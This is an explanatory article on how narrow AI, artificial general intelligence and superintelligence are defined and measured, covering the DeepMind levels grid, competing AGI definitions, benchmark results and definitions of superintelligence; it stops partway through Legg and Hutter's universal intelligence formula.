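# Narrow AI, Artificial General Intelligence and Superintelligence: How They Differ and Why the Gap Between AGI and ASI Matters

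## The three terms and the two scales behind them

Writers commonly sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems into three levels. *Narrow AI* performs well, sometimes far better than people, but only in one or a few domains; a chess program is the usual example. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning or learning a new subject. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI), often just "superintelligence", far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Narrow AI has existed for decades. Whether anyone has built AGI depends a good deal on the definition, and nobody has built ASI.

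Narrow AI, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are not quite three levels on a single scale, because the terms mix two measurements. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks a system can do or learn. Performance is how well it does a given task, and a claim about performance means little unless it names a comparison group, such as the median adult, a skilled professional, the best individual alive or a large organised group. A high level of one does not imply a high level of the other. Stockfish, a free chess program, plays better than any human but can do nothing else. A ten-year-old plays chess badly but can follow a story and learn a card game by watching one round. Which of the two is "more intelligent" depends on the scale used.

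### A grid with two axes

The usual reference for this picture is a table in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Its columns divide breadth into narrow and general, and its rows divide performance into six levels, numbered from zero. The middle levels are defined by percentiles. For example, a system is "expert" at a task if it does at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The version below keeps a few of the paper's own examples, which date from 2023 and 2024. The examples for level 0 and the wording for level 1 follow a plain-language account, *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024).

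| Level | Compared with people | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | n/a | A calculator | Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where real people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models on short essays and simple code | None yet |
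| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; a system here would be an ASI |

The June 2024 revision of the paper uses "exceptional" instead of "virtuoso". Deep Blue is the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo is DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at that task.

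The narrow column is full, but when the paper came out, the general column was empty below its first AI entry. Engineers achieved very high performance long before they achieved breadth. The three everyday terms cover unequal parts of the grid. "Narrow AI" covers a whole column, from simple rule-based programs to Stockfish. "ASI" covers only the bottom cell of the general column. "AGI" covers part of that column, and definitions differ on how far down a system must be to qualify.

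A language model is a program that has learned to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Morris and colleagues place these models in two cells, as emerging AGI overall and as competent narrow AI for a subset of tasks such as short essays. Listing them twice is reasonable because any single label would leave out part of what people now call a jagged profile, a pattern of abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Morris and colleagues also note that a general system at level 1 may perform at level 2 or even level 3 on some of its tasks.

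It is hard to assign a system to a row by percentile, even for one task. Morris and colleagues rate Dall-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, as expert because its pictures beat what most people can draw. They withhold the next level because it sometimes draws hands with the wrong number of fingers. They add that it may be only competent in practice, since most users cannot write the prompts that get the best out of it. Salim's ratings for the same kind of program vary even more, from emerging if the test is whether it makes mistakes no person would, to virtuoso if the test is whether 99% of people could have made the picture.

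The columns have their own trouble. Which tasks does a system have to master to count as general, and how many of them? Morris and colleagues leave both questions open. They guess that the required share of tasks will be very high but short of 100%, on the sensible ground that individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026)

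 credits the grid with treating generality as an explicit axis. It marks the grid down because the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification, and because no fixed procedure governs how the levels or the choice of tests would change over time.

A more basic complaint is that breadth should be treated as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in levels, and one of the higher levels is successful operation across the majority of human cognitive task domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, presents this as a direct criticism of the narrow/general split. The criticism seems right. A system that can do half of what an office worker does fits neither category, and people end up arguing over which one to put it in.

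The two scales have held up better than the details. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the same two scales but call them versatility and proficiency. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the DeepMind grid and criticizes existing tests on both scales, because they do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

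### Where the words came from

Nobody designed the three terms as a set, which goes some way to explaining why they fit together badly.

The idea behind ASI is the oldest. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, an entry in an online history of information, traces it to a paper that Good, a British mathematician, published in 1965. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Both scales are already in that phrase, each near its maximum: *all* the activities, and *far* surpass. (Good also argued that such a machine would design better machines, an argument with a long career of its own.)

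The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the modern term similarly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they perform much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known.

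The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), but the phrase did not catch on at the time. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be conscious.

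The phrase came up again about five years later. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities, provisionally titled "Real AI", which they knew would annoy people. Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". TIME also reports that Legg came up with the phrase independently of Gubrud. Goertzel did not love it but used it for the book and then everywhere else. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

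The main competing term at the time was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured. Goertzel objected to it because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and because its natural opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for something like Deep Blue. Kurzweil avoided the second problem by contrasting strong AI with "narrow AI", the one of his two terms that caught on.

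Gubrud wrote "rival *or surpass*", and Goertzel describes the book's subject as broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". So AGI originally referred to breadth, with a minimum level of performance but no maximum. On that usage, a superintelligence would be a very capable AGI. The convention that AGI means roughly human level, and ASI the level above it, turned a term for breadth into a term for a level of performance. Goertzel had formally distinguished "generality of intelligence" from "degree of intelligence" in a paper for a 2010 conference, well before the DeepMind grid.

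### Narrow AI and its hard cases

The definition of narrow AI limits a system's breadth but not its performance, so a narrow system can be superhuman, as Stockfish and AlphaFold are. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* similarly lists AlphaFold and Deep Blue as arguably "a narrow version of superhuman intelligence". Making a chess engine better at chess does not bring it closer to AGI, because its breadth stays the same.

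The word "domain" in the definition is ambiguous, because almost any system looks narrow if its job is described broadly enough. A language model could be said to do only one thing, produce text, but so could a lawyer who works entirely by email. It is fairer to count the kinds of task that people themselves tell apart, such as translating a contract, finding a bug in a program or explaining a blood test, even if one system does them all by producing text.

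AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, is harder to classify because its learning method is general but each network it produces is narrow. Given the rules of a board game, the program plays an enormous number of games against itself and adjusts a neural network (a large mathematical function with tunable numbers) based on the results. DeepMind used this method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and got a superhuman player each time. But it trained a separate network for each game. The network that learned chess cannot play Go, and none of the networks can do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

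AlphaZero's method is fairly general, but each player it trains is narrow. Morris and colleagues classify AlphaZero as superhuman narrow AI, which is right for the players. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, lists chess programs and AlphaFold as narrow, but puts MuZero, a later DeepMind system that learns games without being given the rules, under general-purpose AI with the language models. That classification is defensible for the MuZero method but wrong for any one trained player. The mistake is easy to make because the method and the players share a name.

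To judge what a system can do today, we should classify the trained system. The training method matters more for forecasts, because a general method makes the next narrow expert easy to produce. The system and the method can also be hard to separate. A model that can write and run its own training code has, in effect, a general learning method among its skills, and Morris and colleagues count the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality.

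Language models reverse the AlphaZero pattern. Their basic training has one narrow objective, predicting the next piece of text, though developers add further training afterwards. The result is a single system that does thousands of different tasks, including many that no one specifically trained it for. Training on a narrow objective can therefore produce a broad system, because predicting text well across everything people write about requires some grasp of many of those subjects.

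### General models doing specialists' work

For a few years, defenders of specialised AI could reasonably argue that language models were broad, but that people still built dedicated tools for serious technical work. Even OpenAI's earlier protein research with the company Retro Biosciences relied on GPT-4b micro, a model that OpenAI trained on protein data.

That reply got weaker in November 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to one of five target proteins. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs sent to the laboratory (10.9%) bound to their target, with at least one success for every target.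 The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported 19%. These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is loose, but the specialised model probably still did better on this task.

The general models did better on other tasks. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), gives results for several computer-scored tasks. OpenAI's best model, an internal one, succeeded 43.7% of the time at building a new protein around a fixed structural piece, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. At predicting how a small molecule fits against a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialised DiffDock-L scored 50%.

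Two qualifications apply. In the binding experiment, specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and helped choose which candidates to test, so the laboratory result came from a general model working with narrow tools. The GPT-6 models are also weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, which is the task AlphaFold performs, so AlphaFold stays in its cell of the grid.

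Even so, these models do not fit the definition of narrow AI as confined to "one domain or a few." The same family of models writes software and answers legal questions, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra set records in mathematics and science evaluations and scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.

### "All present AI is narrow"

Many explainers still say that every existing AI system is narrow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a system that performs "a single narrow function" at human level or better. It reports that most experts put present AI in this class, and gives Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT as examples. The older form of Siri may fit the definition, but ChatGPT does not. The paper's next paragraph describes ChatGPT's uneven scores across ten cognitive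 domains, strong in mathematics and general knowledge and poor in long-term memory storage. A system with a single function would not have such a range of abilities.

The claim probably survives because the three-rung ladder offers only narrow, general and superintelligent AI, so a writer who is confident that ChatGPT is not yet AGI has to call it narrow. The grid also has a cell for systems that are broad and uneven, and Morris and colleagues were already placing chatbots there in 2023.

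The leading language models are too broad to count as narrow AI. A better argument for still calling them narrow is that they cover many tasks because their training text covered them, and that they have little of the human ability to take on something truly new and retain what they learned. On this view, a language model is a very large bundle of narrow skills. The weakness in lasting learning is real, and it is a strong reason to hesitate before calling these models AGI. But the argument concerns how a model acquired its breadth and how well it can extend it, and a model that can help a user with a tax form and a protein in the same afternoon is broad however it acquired those skills. The remaining dispute is over how well, and how evenly, a broad system must perform to count as AGI.

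## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Most definitions of AGI use the phrase "human level" or something similar, but they differ on what it means. A usable definition has to specify which people a system must match and on which tasks. It also needs a rule for combining the results, since no system is equally good at everything. Writers tend to debate the people and the tasks but leave the rule unstated, although the rule alone can determine whether a system with uneven abilities counts as AGI.

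### The median person and the combined experts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, sets a fairly low bar. It defines an AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as one person, meaning that it reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The report equates this with the "competent" row of the DeepMind grid, but the match is inexact because the grid compares a system with skilled adults, and the difference is large for any task that takes training. The median human cannot read a chest X-ray, so a system could reach that level and still be useless at the task, whereas the grid would require it to match the median radiologist.

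The median person also becomes more capable as tools and education improve, so Genewein and colleagues compare AI only with today's individuals. Otherwise, they point out, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the job.

*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, sets a much higher standard. His "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and it can learn new skills and apply them in new fields. Aguirre acknowledges that no human meets this standard, which describes the abilities a large group of top experts would have if they could be combined into one mind. He calls general systems at average human level "weak" AGI and those at expert level "partial" AGI.

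Aguirre distrusts the phrase "human level" because people differ so much at any kind of mental work. That is a good reason to name a percentile, but not to choose the highest one. His better, practical argument is that his thresholds mark changes in what AI does to society, and a system that could run a company without help would certainly bring such a change.

These two definitions differ enough to make forecasts hard to compare, since two people who both expect AGI by 2030 may be expecting very different systems. According to Genewein and colleagues, a system that performs at expert level, but not above it, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. In Aguirre's scheme, the same system would not yet clearly be full AGI.

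### Ten domains, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a standard between the two, requiring an AGI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency "of a well-educated adult". It bases its tasks on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. The theory yields ten domains, each worth ten points out of 100, and physical skills do not count. Many of the tests are easy for people, such as saying whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

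The two models with published scores did as follows:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
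| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's scores are very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide such weaknesses by relying on a model's strengths. For example, a model that cannot retain last week's conversations can reread them if its context window (the text it can take in at once) is long enough, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. These workarounds are useful, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect rereading to fail on work that builds up context over days or weeks.

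In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* described a score of 100 within a year as unlikely. Its website shows scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no published figure for the models of late 2026. Using GPT-5's score of 57 as a measure of present AI would be a mistake, given how much has changed since then.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also divides cognition into ten faculties, but its list is different. It has separate entries for attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), but none for mathematics. The paper proposes comparing an AI with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The AI would receive a percentile for each faculty but no overall score. A system below the median on any faculty would count as having significant weaknesses.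 Good tests for several faculties, including learning and attention, do not exist yet, so the paper is mainly a plan for measuring AGI.

### One profile, several verdicts

An invented example shows how much depends on the combining rule. Set the median adult's performance at 1 in each of ten domains. A system scores 3 in eight of them and 0.5 in the other two. Its average is (8 × 3 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 2.5, and its minimum is 0.5. Other rules give other answers:

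| Rule | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 2.5 | Far above human level |
| Geometric mean | 2.1 | Well above human level |
| Harmonic mean | 1.5 | Above human level |
| Average with each domain capped at 1 | 0.9 | Close to AGI, but short of it |
| Share of domains at or above the median | 8 of 10 | AGI, if "most" is enough |
| Minimum | 0.5 | Not AGI |

An averaging rule lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another, while a coverage rule requires a minimum level in every domain. Which rule is more sensible depends on what the weak domains prevent the system from doing. A system with poor musical judgment and slow reactions can still do most office work. But tripling a system's general knowledge will not make up for poor memory and planning, just as a brilliant lawyer could not keep a practice going while forgetting every client overnight.

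*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores systems with a capped average. No domain can earn more than ten points, so superhuman mathematics cannot make up for missing memory, and a system reaches 100 only with full marks in every domain. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still earns nine points, and doubts that anything unable to retain new information across sessions can be generally intelligent. This is a fair objection to using the total to measure how far a system is from AGI, but it does not show that the definition would count such a system as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a model could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

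Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns the choice of rule into a dial. For *n* domain scores *s*, the combined score is

AGI*ₚ* = ( (*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) / *n* )^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores weigh more heavily. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and approaches the minimum as *p* goes to minus infinity. On GPT-5's domain scores, Fourati gets 58 for the ordinary average (the original total is 57), 16 for the geometric mean and 0 for the harmonic mean. The geometric mean would also be 0 if Fourati didn't replace zero scores with a tiny positive number.

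Fourati's preferred summary averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. Fourati supports it by pointing out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle test. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated tests have no common unit. Varying *p* is more useful for showing what each rule rewards. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30% and its other scores stayed the same, the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54.

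One problem with coverage rules is that most people fail them. If AGI required beating the median in all ten domains, and the ten abilities were independent, one adult in 1,024 would pass. Real abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but a rule that excludes most educated adults is an odd test of human-level intelligence. The verdict also depends on how finely someone divides cognition. With a thousand tasks instead of ten domains, every system and every person will fall below the median on at least one. Requiring only "most cognitive tasks" avoids this, but it would let a system qualify despite a crippling weakness in the remaining tasks.

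The choice of units is also a problem. "Three times the median" makes sense for typing speed, but its meaning is unclear for reading comprehension. Percentiles avoid this problem, but they don't distinguish a system that barely beats the best people from one that far surpasses them, since both would score at the 99th percentile.

Any rule that waits for a system's weaker abilities has a further consequence. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are. By the time the weak domains in the invented profile rise from 0.5 to 1, the strong ones will probably have moved well beyond 3. (Whether such a system might reach superintelligence without ever passing through a human-level stage is a separate question.)

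### Learning instead of performance

The definitions so far are based on what a system can do. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this is the wrong measure, because developers can raise performance on known tasks with enough training data. He instead measures how efficiently a system learns a new skill. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his tests, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and to do so "as efficiently as a human can".

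The tests are puzzles that people can solve without training. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two of them solved it. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, puts the player in a small game world without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The leading models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were very uneven. In July it still scored below 8% on these simple puzzle games, although it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem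 in mathematics.

Part of that gap came from the test setup. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes the game to it and sends back its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. The same issue arose with GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it writes down, and 99.9% with one that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves.

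ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a common test for all developers and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The other harness seems fairer for comparing AI with people, since a human player remembers their reasoning from one move to the next. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* likewise favours testing the whole system with its built-in tools, though it concedes that a system could then be rated more intelligent just because it was given a new tool.

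By November the choice of harness mattered less to the headline scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

The efficiency result is more surprising than the scores. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it, which is stricter than a median that includes people who gave up. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to go on separating people from AI. Astra was less cost-efficient than people, at least with the standard harness. Its 62.7% run cost about $26,000, while human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

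ARC Prize says it is "not claiming" that the system is AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It had already said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet's definition covers *any* skill a human can learn, and a set of small games can only sample a few. The games also test learning within a session, but not whether the player still has the skill a month later, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in the ten-domain test. Still, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his own AGI forecast forward.

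### Money and paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This definition is attractive because it ties AGI to something people care about without requiring a theory of intelligence. But nobody can apply it by examining a model alone, because it requires evidence about how much of the economy's work the model can do and how much supervision it needs. "Most economically valuable work" also includes a great deal of physical labour, unless someone adds the word "cognitive".

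A cruder version reportedly appeared in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, where AGI meant AI that generates $100 billion. *A Definition of AGI* describes the sum as profit and *Keep the Future Human* as revenue. Either way, it is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. Conversely, if five companies built equally brilliant systems and competed on price, customers might keep most of the gains, and none of the five would have AGI by this standard. The definition had legal force while the Microsoft agreement attached consequences to reaching AGI, but by September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying that the term no longer had any contractual effect.

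The charter's definition at least suggests what to measure, and the Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring it. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents, given freelance projects that clients had paid for, produce work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Much stronger models have come out since, so that figure is weak evidence about AI in late 2026.

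The comparison group is demanding, since the median adult could not complete most professional freelance projects. A system could therefore fail at most of them and still be an AGI in the median-human sense. But it would hardly be outperforming humans at most valuable work, as the charter requires, even if physical jobs were excluded.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

OpenAI came close to announcing AGI when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that executives thought the release might mark the moment when AI equalled human capabilities. But Brockman did not say that Astra met the charter's definition. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in remarks that Siegler (2026) quotes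 from the technology site The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He suggested that future observers might look back at Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival.

Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which seems right in this case. A claim to be in an AGI era is much harder to disprove than a claim to have built systems that outperform people at most valuable work. The benchmarks that week were also inconclusive. Pixel Magazine notes that the research group Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 benchmarks in one index, put Astra clearly first, while another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, gave it the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and placed it behind Claude Fable 5.1.

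There is nevertheless a serious case that AGI is here. One model can write software, prove theorems, explain a legal contract and learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than a typical person. Few people can do even the first two. If AGI means the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "most" means more than half, the burden of proof seems to fall on anyone who denies that it has arrived. Genewein and colleagues use that definition and still deny it, describing current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". They do not list the missing tasks. The most likely candidates depend on lasting memory and on judgment over long stretches of work. How much these tasks matter depends again on whether one counts the tasks a model can do or judges it by its weakest ability.

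The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied to OpenAI on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the system impressive and its ARC-AGI results "great", but denied that they proved AGI. He questioned how robust the ability was, and expected the system to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world and to perform best in areas where someone can verify the answer. ARC-AGI-3 is such an area because it has fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus also wrote that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance.

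Another response is that the argument has no answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, and checks it against several families of definition. The claim holds only under definitions based on task performance. It cannot be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI is replacing labour. The paper's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so its finding that the claim fails under Chollet's approach needs to be revisited in light of ARC-AGI-3. Even so, the definitions measure different things, so better data on one will not settle another.

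The paper goes further and likens AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, such as art or democracy. People who use these words competently still disagree about them, because using them expresses approval as well as describing something. The reaction to a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model fits this pattern. Researchers largely agreed on what the model had done but argued about whether it deserved the name.

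This is why people keep arguing about the term, but it is still coherent. "Adult" has no natural boundary either, and people use it without much trouble. Once someone states the comparison group, the tasks and the combining rule, it is usually possible to say whether a system is AGI, or at least to test it. As of late 2026, the answer is plausibly yes if the standard is matching the median person on most tasks, and clearly no if it is matching Aguirre's top experts on essentially all tasks. Legislatures have set a legal age for adulthood, but no equivalent body has defined AGI. The Microsoft contract once gave one definition some official standing, but since that trigger disappeared, a company can welcome the AGI era without having to define AGI.

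## What counts as superintelligence

Superintelligence is easier to define than AGI in one respect. A superintelligent system has to beat people at virtually everything, so the method of averaging its strong and weak scores matters much less. The difficulty is saying which people it has to beat, and by how much. The main definitions disagree, for example, about whether to call a system a superintelligence if it could outperform every living scientist but still get less done than a pharmaceutical company.

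### From one clever person to a whole research field

Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with individuals, requiring it to far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, "however clever". Because this covers every person and every intellectual activity, the machine would have to beat the best chess player at chess, the best lawyer at law and so on, which is much harder than beating one polymath. Read literally, his definition excludes a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity except one.

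Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence less strictly than Good does, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows for a few exceptions, and "of interest" leaves out skills that nobody cares about. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) returns to the stricter wording and describes superintelligent agents as better than humans "at any task". Neither Good nor Bostrom requires the machine to outperform an organisation, and neither quantifies "far" or "greatly".

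Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that reliably outperforms, on virtually all tasks, a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, which is roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts have ten years to work on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. The system has to do better in at most one year, a tenth of the time. Even 10,000 experts would put in 100,000 person-years of work over the decade.

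They chose such a large group because a single AI can run as millions of copies at once, as language models already do, and it is unclear whether to count the copies as one individual or as a crowd. Setting the bar high enough for a crowd makes it unnecessary to decide. The human group is also judged by the best result it could achieve, whether by working together or by relying on one member. In a chess match, for example, the experts could let their strongest player choose the moves. This answers Bostrom's point that organisations are bad at some things, such as conversation.

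Nobody can run this comparison, since it would mean equipping tens of thousands of experts as if it were 2010 and waiting ten years. Researchers can only estimate what those experts would have achieved, and past attempts can help. Among recent AI results, Genewein and colleagues list OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. Mathematicians had studied these equations for decades without finding such a proof. An AI system therefore outdid the field on this problem, although the field never had tens of thousands of people working on it full time. Outdoing a field on one problem, or even across one subject, is not enough to make a system an ASI, which is why AlphaFold does not qualify.

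### Why the experts have 2010 technology

The fixed date stops the human side from winning by building an ASI and having it do the task. Genewein and colleagues assume that a group starting with 2010 technology could not build one within ten years, and the history of AI partly supports this. Real AI researchers started with the same technology and had ten years of improving computer chips, which the imaginary experts would not have. By 2020 they had produced GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs but was nowhere near superintelligent.

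With a fixed date, some of the system's lead will come from better tools instead of better thinking. A laboratory in 2010 could spend months or years working out a protein structure that AlphaFold now predicts quickly. An AI with access to AlphaFold would easily beat the 2010 experts at this, but so would a biology student with the same program. The problem gets worse with time, and by 2050 an ordinary company might beat the 2010 experts at many tasks. Restricting the AI to 2010 technology as well would be fairer, but that is hard when its training data includes what people have published since.

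Another definition, "human obsolescence", would avoid dates by counting a system as an ASI if it performs about as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping it. Genewein and colleagues reject this definition partly because it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one. People who work with powerful AI may keep contributing something long after the AI alone has overtaken every human organisation. For example, a system that did a research field's work in a month would fail the test if advice from a few specialists still improved its results.

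They also think the definition makes it easy to overlook that people would still have to use the ASI to produce things they found worthwhile. A system might design a town better than any planner, but the residents would still have to decide what kind of town they wanted. This is a good objection to the word "obsolescence" but a weaker one to the definition, which only compares the system's performance with and without help. The better reason to reject the definition is that it sets too high a standard.

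### Systems between the two bars

A system at expert level in everything falls in the wide gap between the median person and a research field. Genewein and colleagues are inclined to call it a superintelligence even though none of its abilities would be superhuman. The argument is that no person is an expert in everything. A question about both tax law and soil chemistry normally takes two experts, who may have trouble understanding each other.

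A system that easily beats the best individual in every field but cannot match a large organisation is harder to classify. Good and Bostrom would call it a superintelligence, but Genewein and colleagues would not. How long this disagreement would matter depends on how well copies of the system work together. If a million copies could cooperate like a well-run company, the system might meet the stricter definition almost as soon as it met the looser one.

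### A score that does not mention humans

All these definitions measure machines against people. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that did not. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that an IQ score only gives a person's standing relative to a larger group. This works poorly for machines, because some may perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the group changes whenever engineers build a better one. So they proposed an absolute score for any agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them:

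Υ(*π*) = Σ*ₘ* 2^(−*K*(*m*)) × *V*(*π*, *m*)

Here *π* is the agent and *m* is an environment, which can be any world or game that a computer could simulate. The environment's rules fix what the agent observes and how much reward it gets for its actions. *V*(*π*, *m*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*m*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The Σ sums the products over all computable environments.

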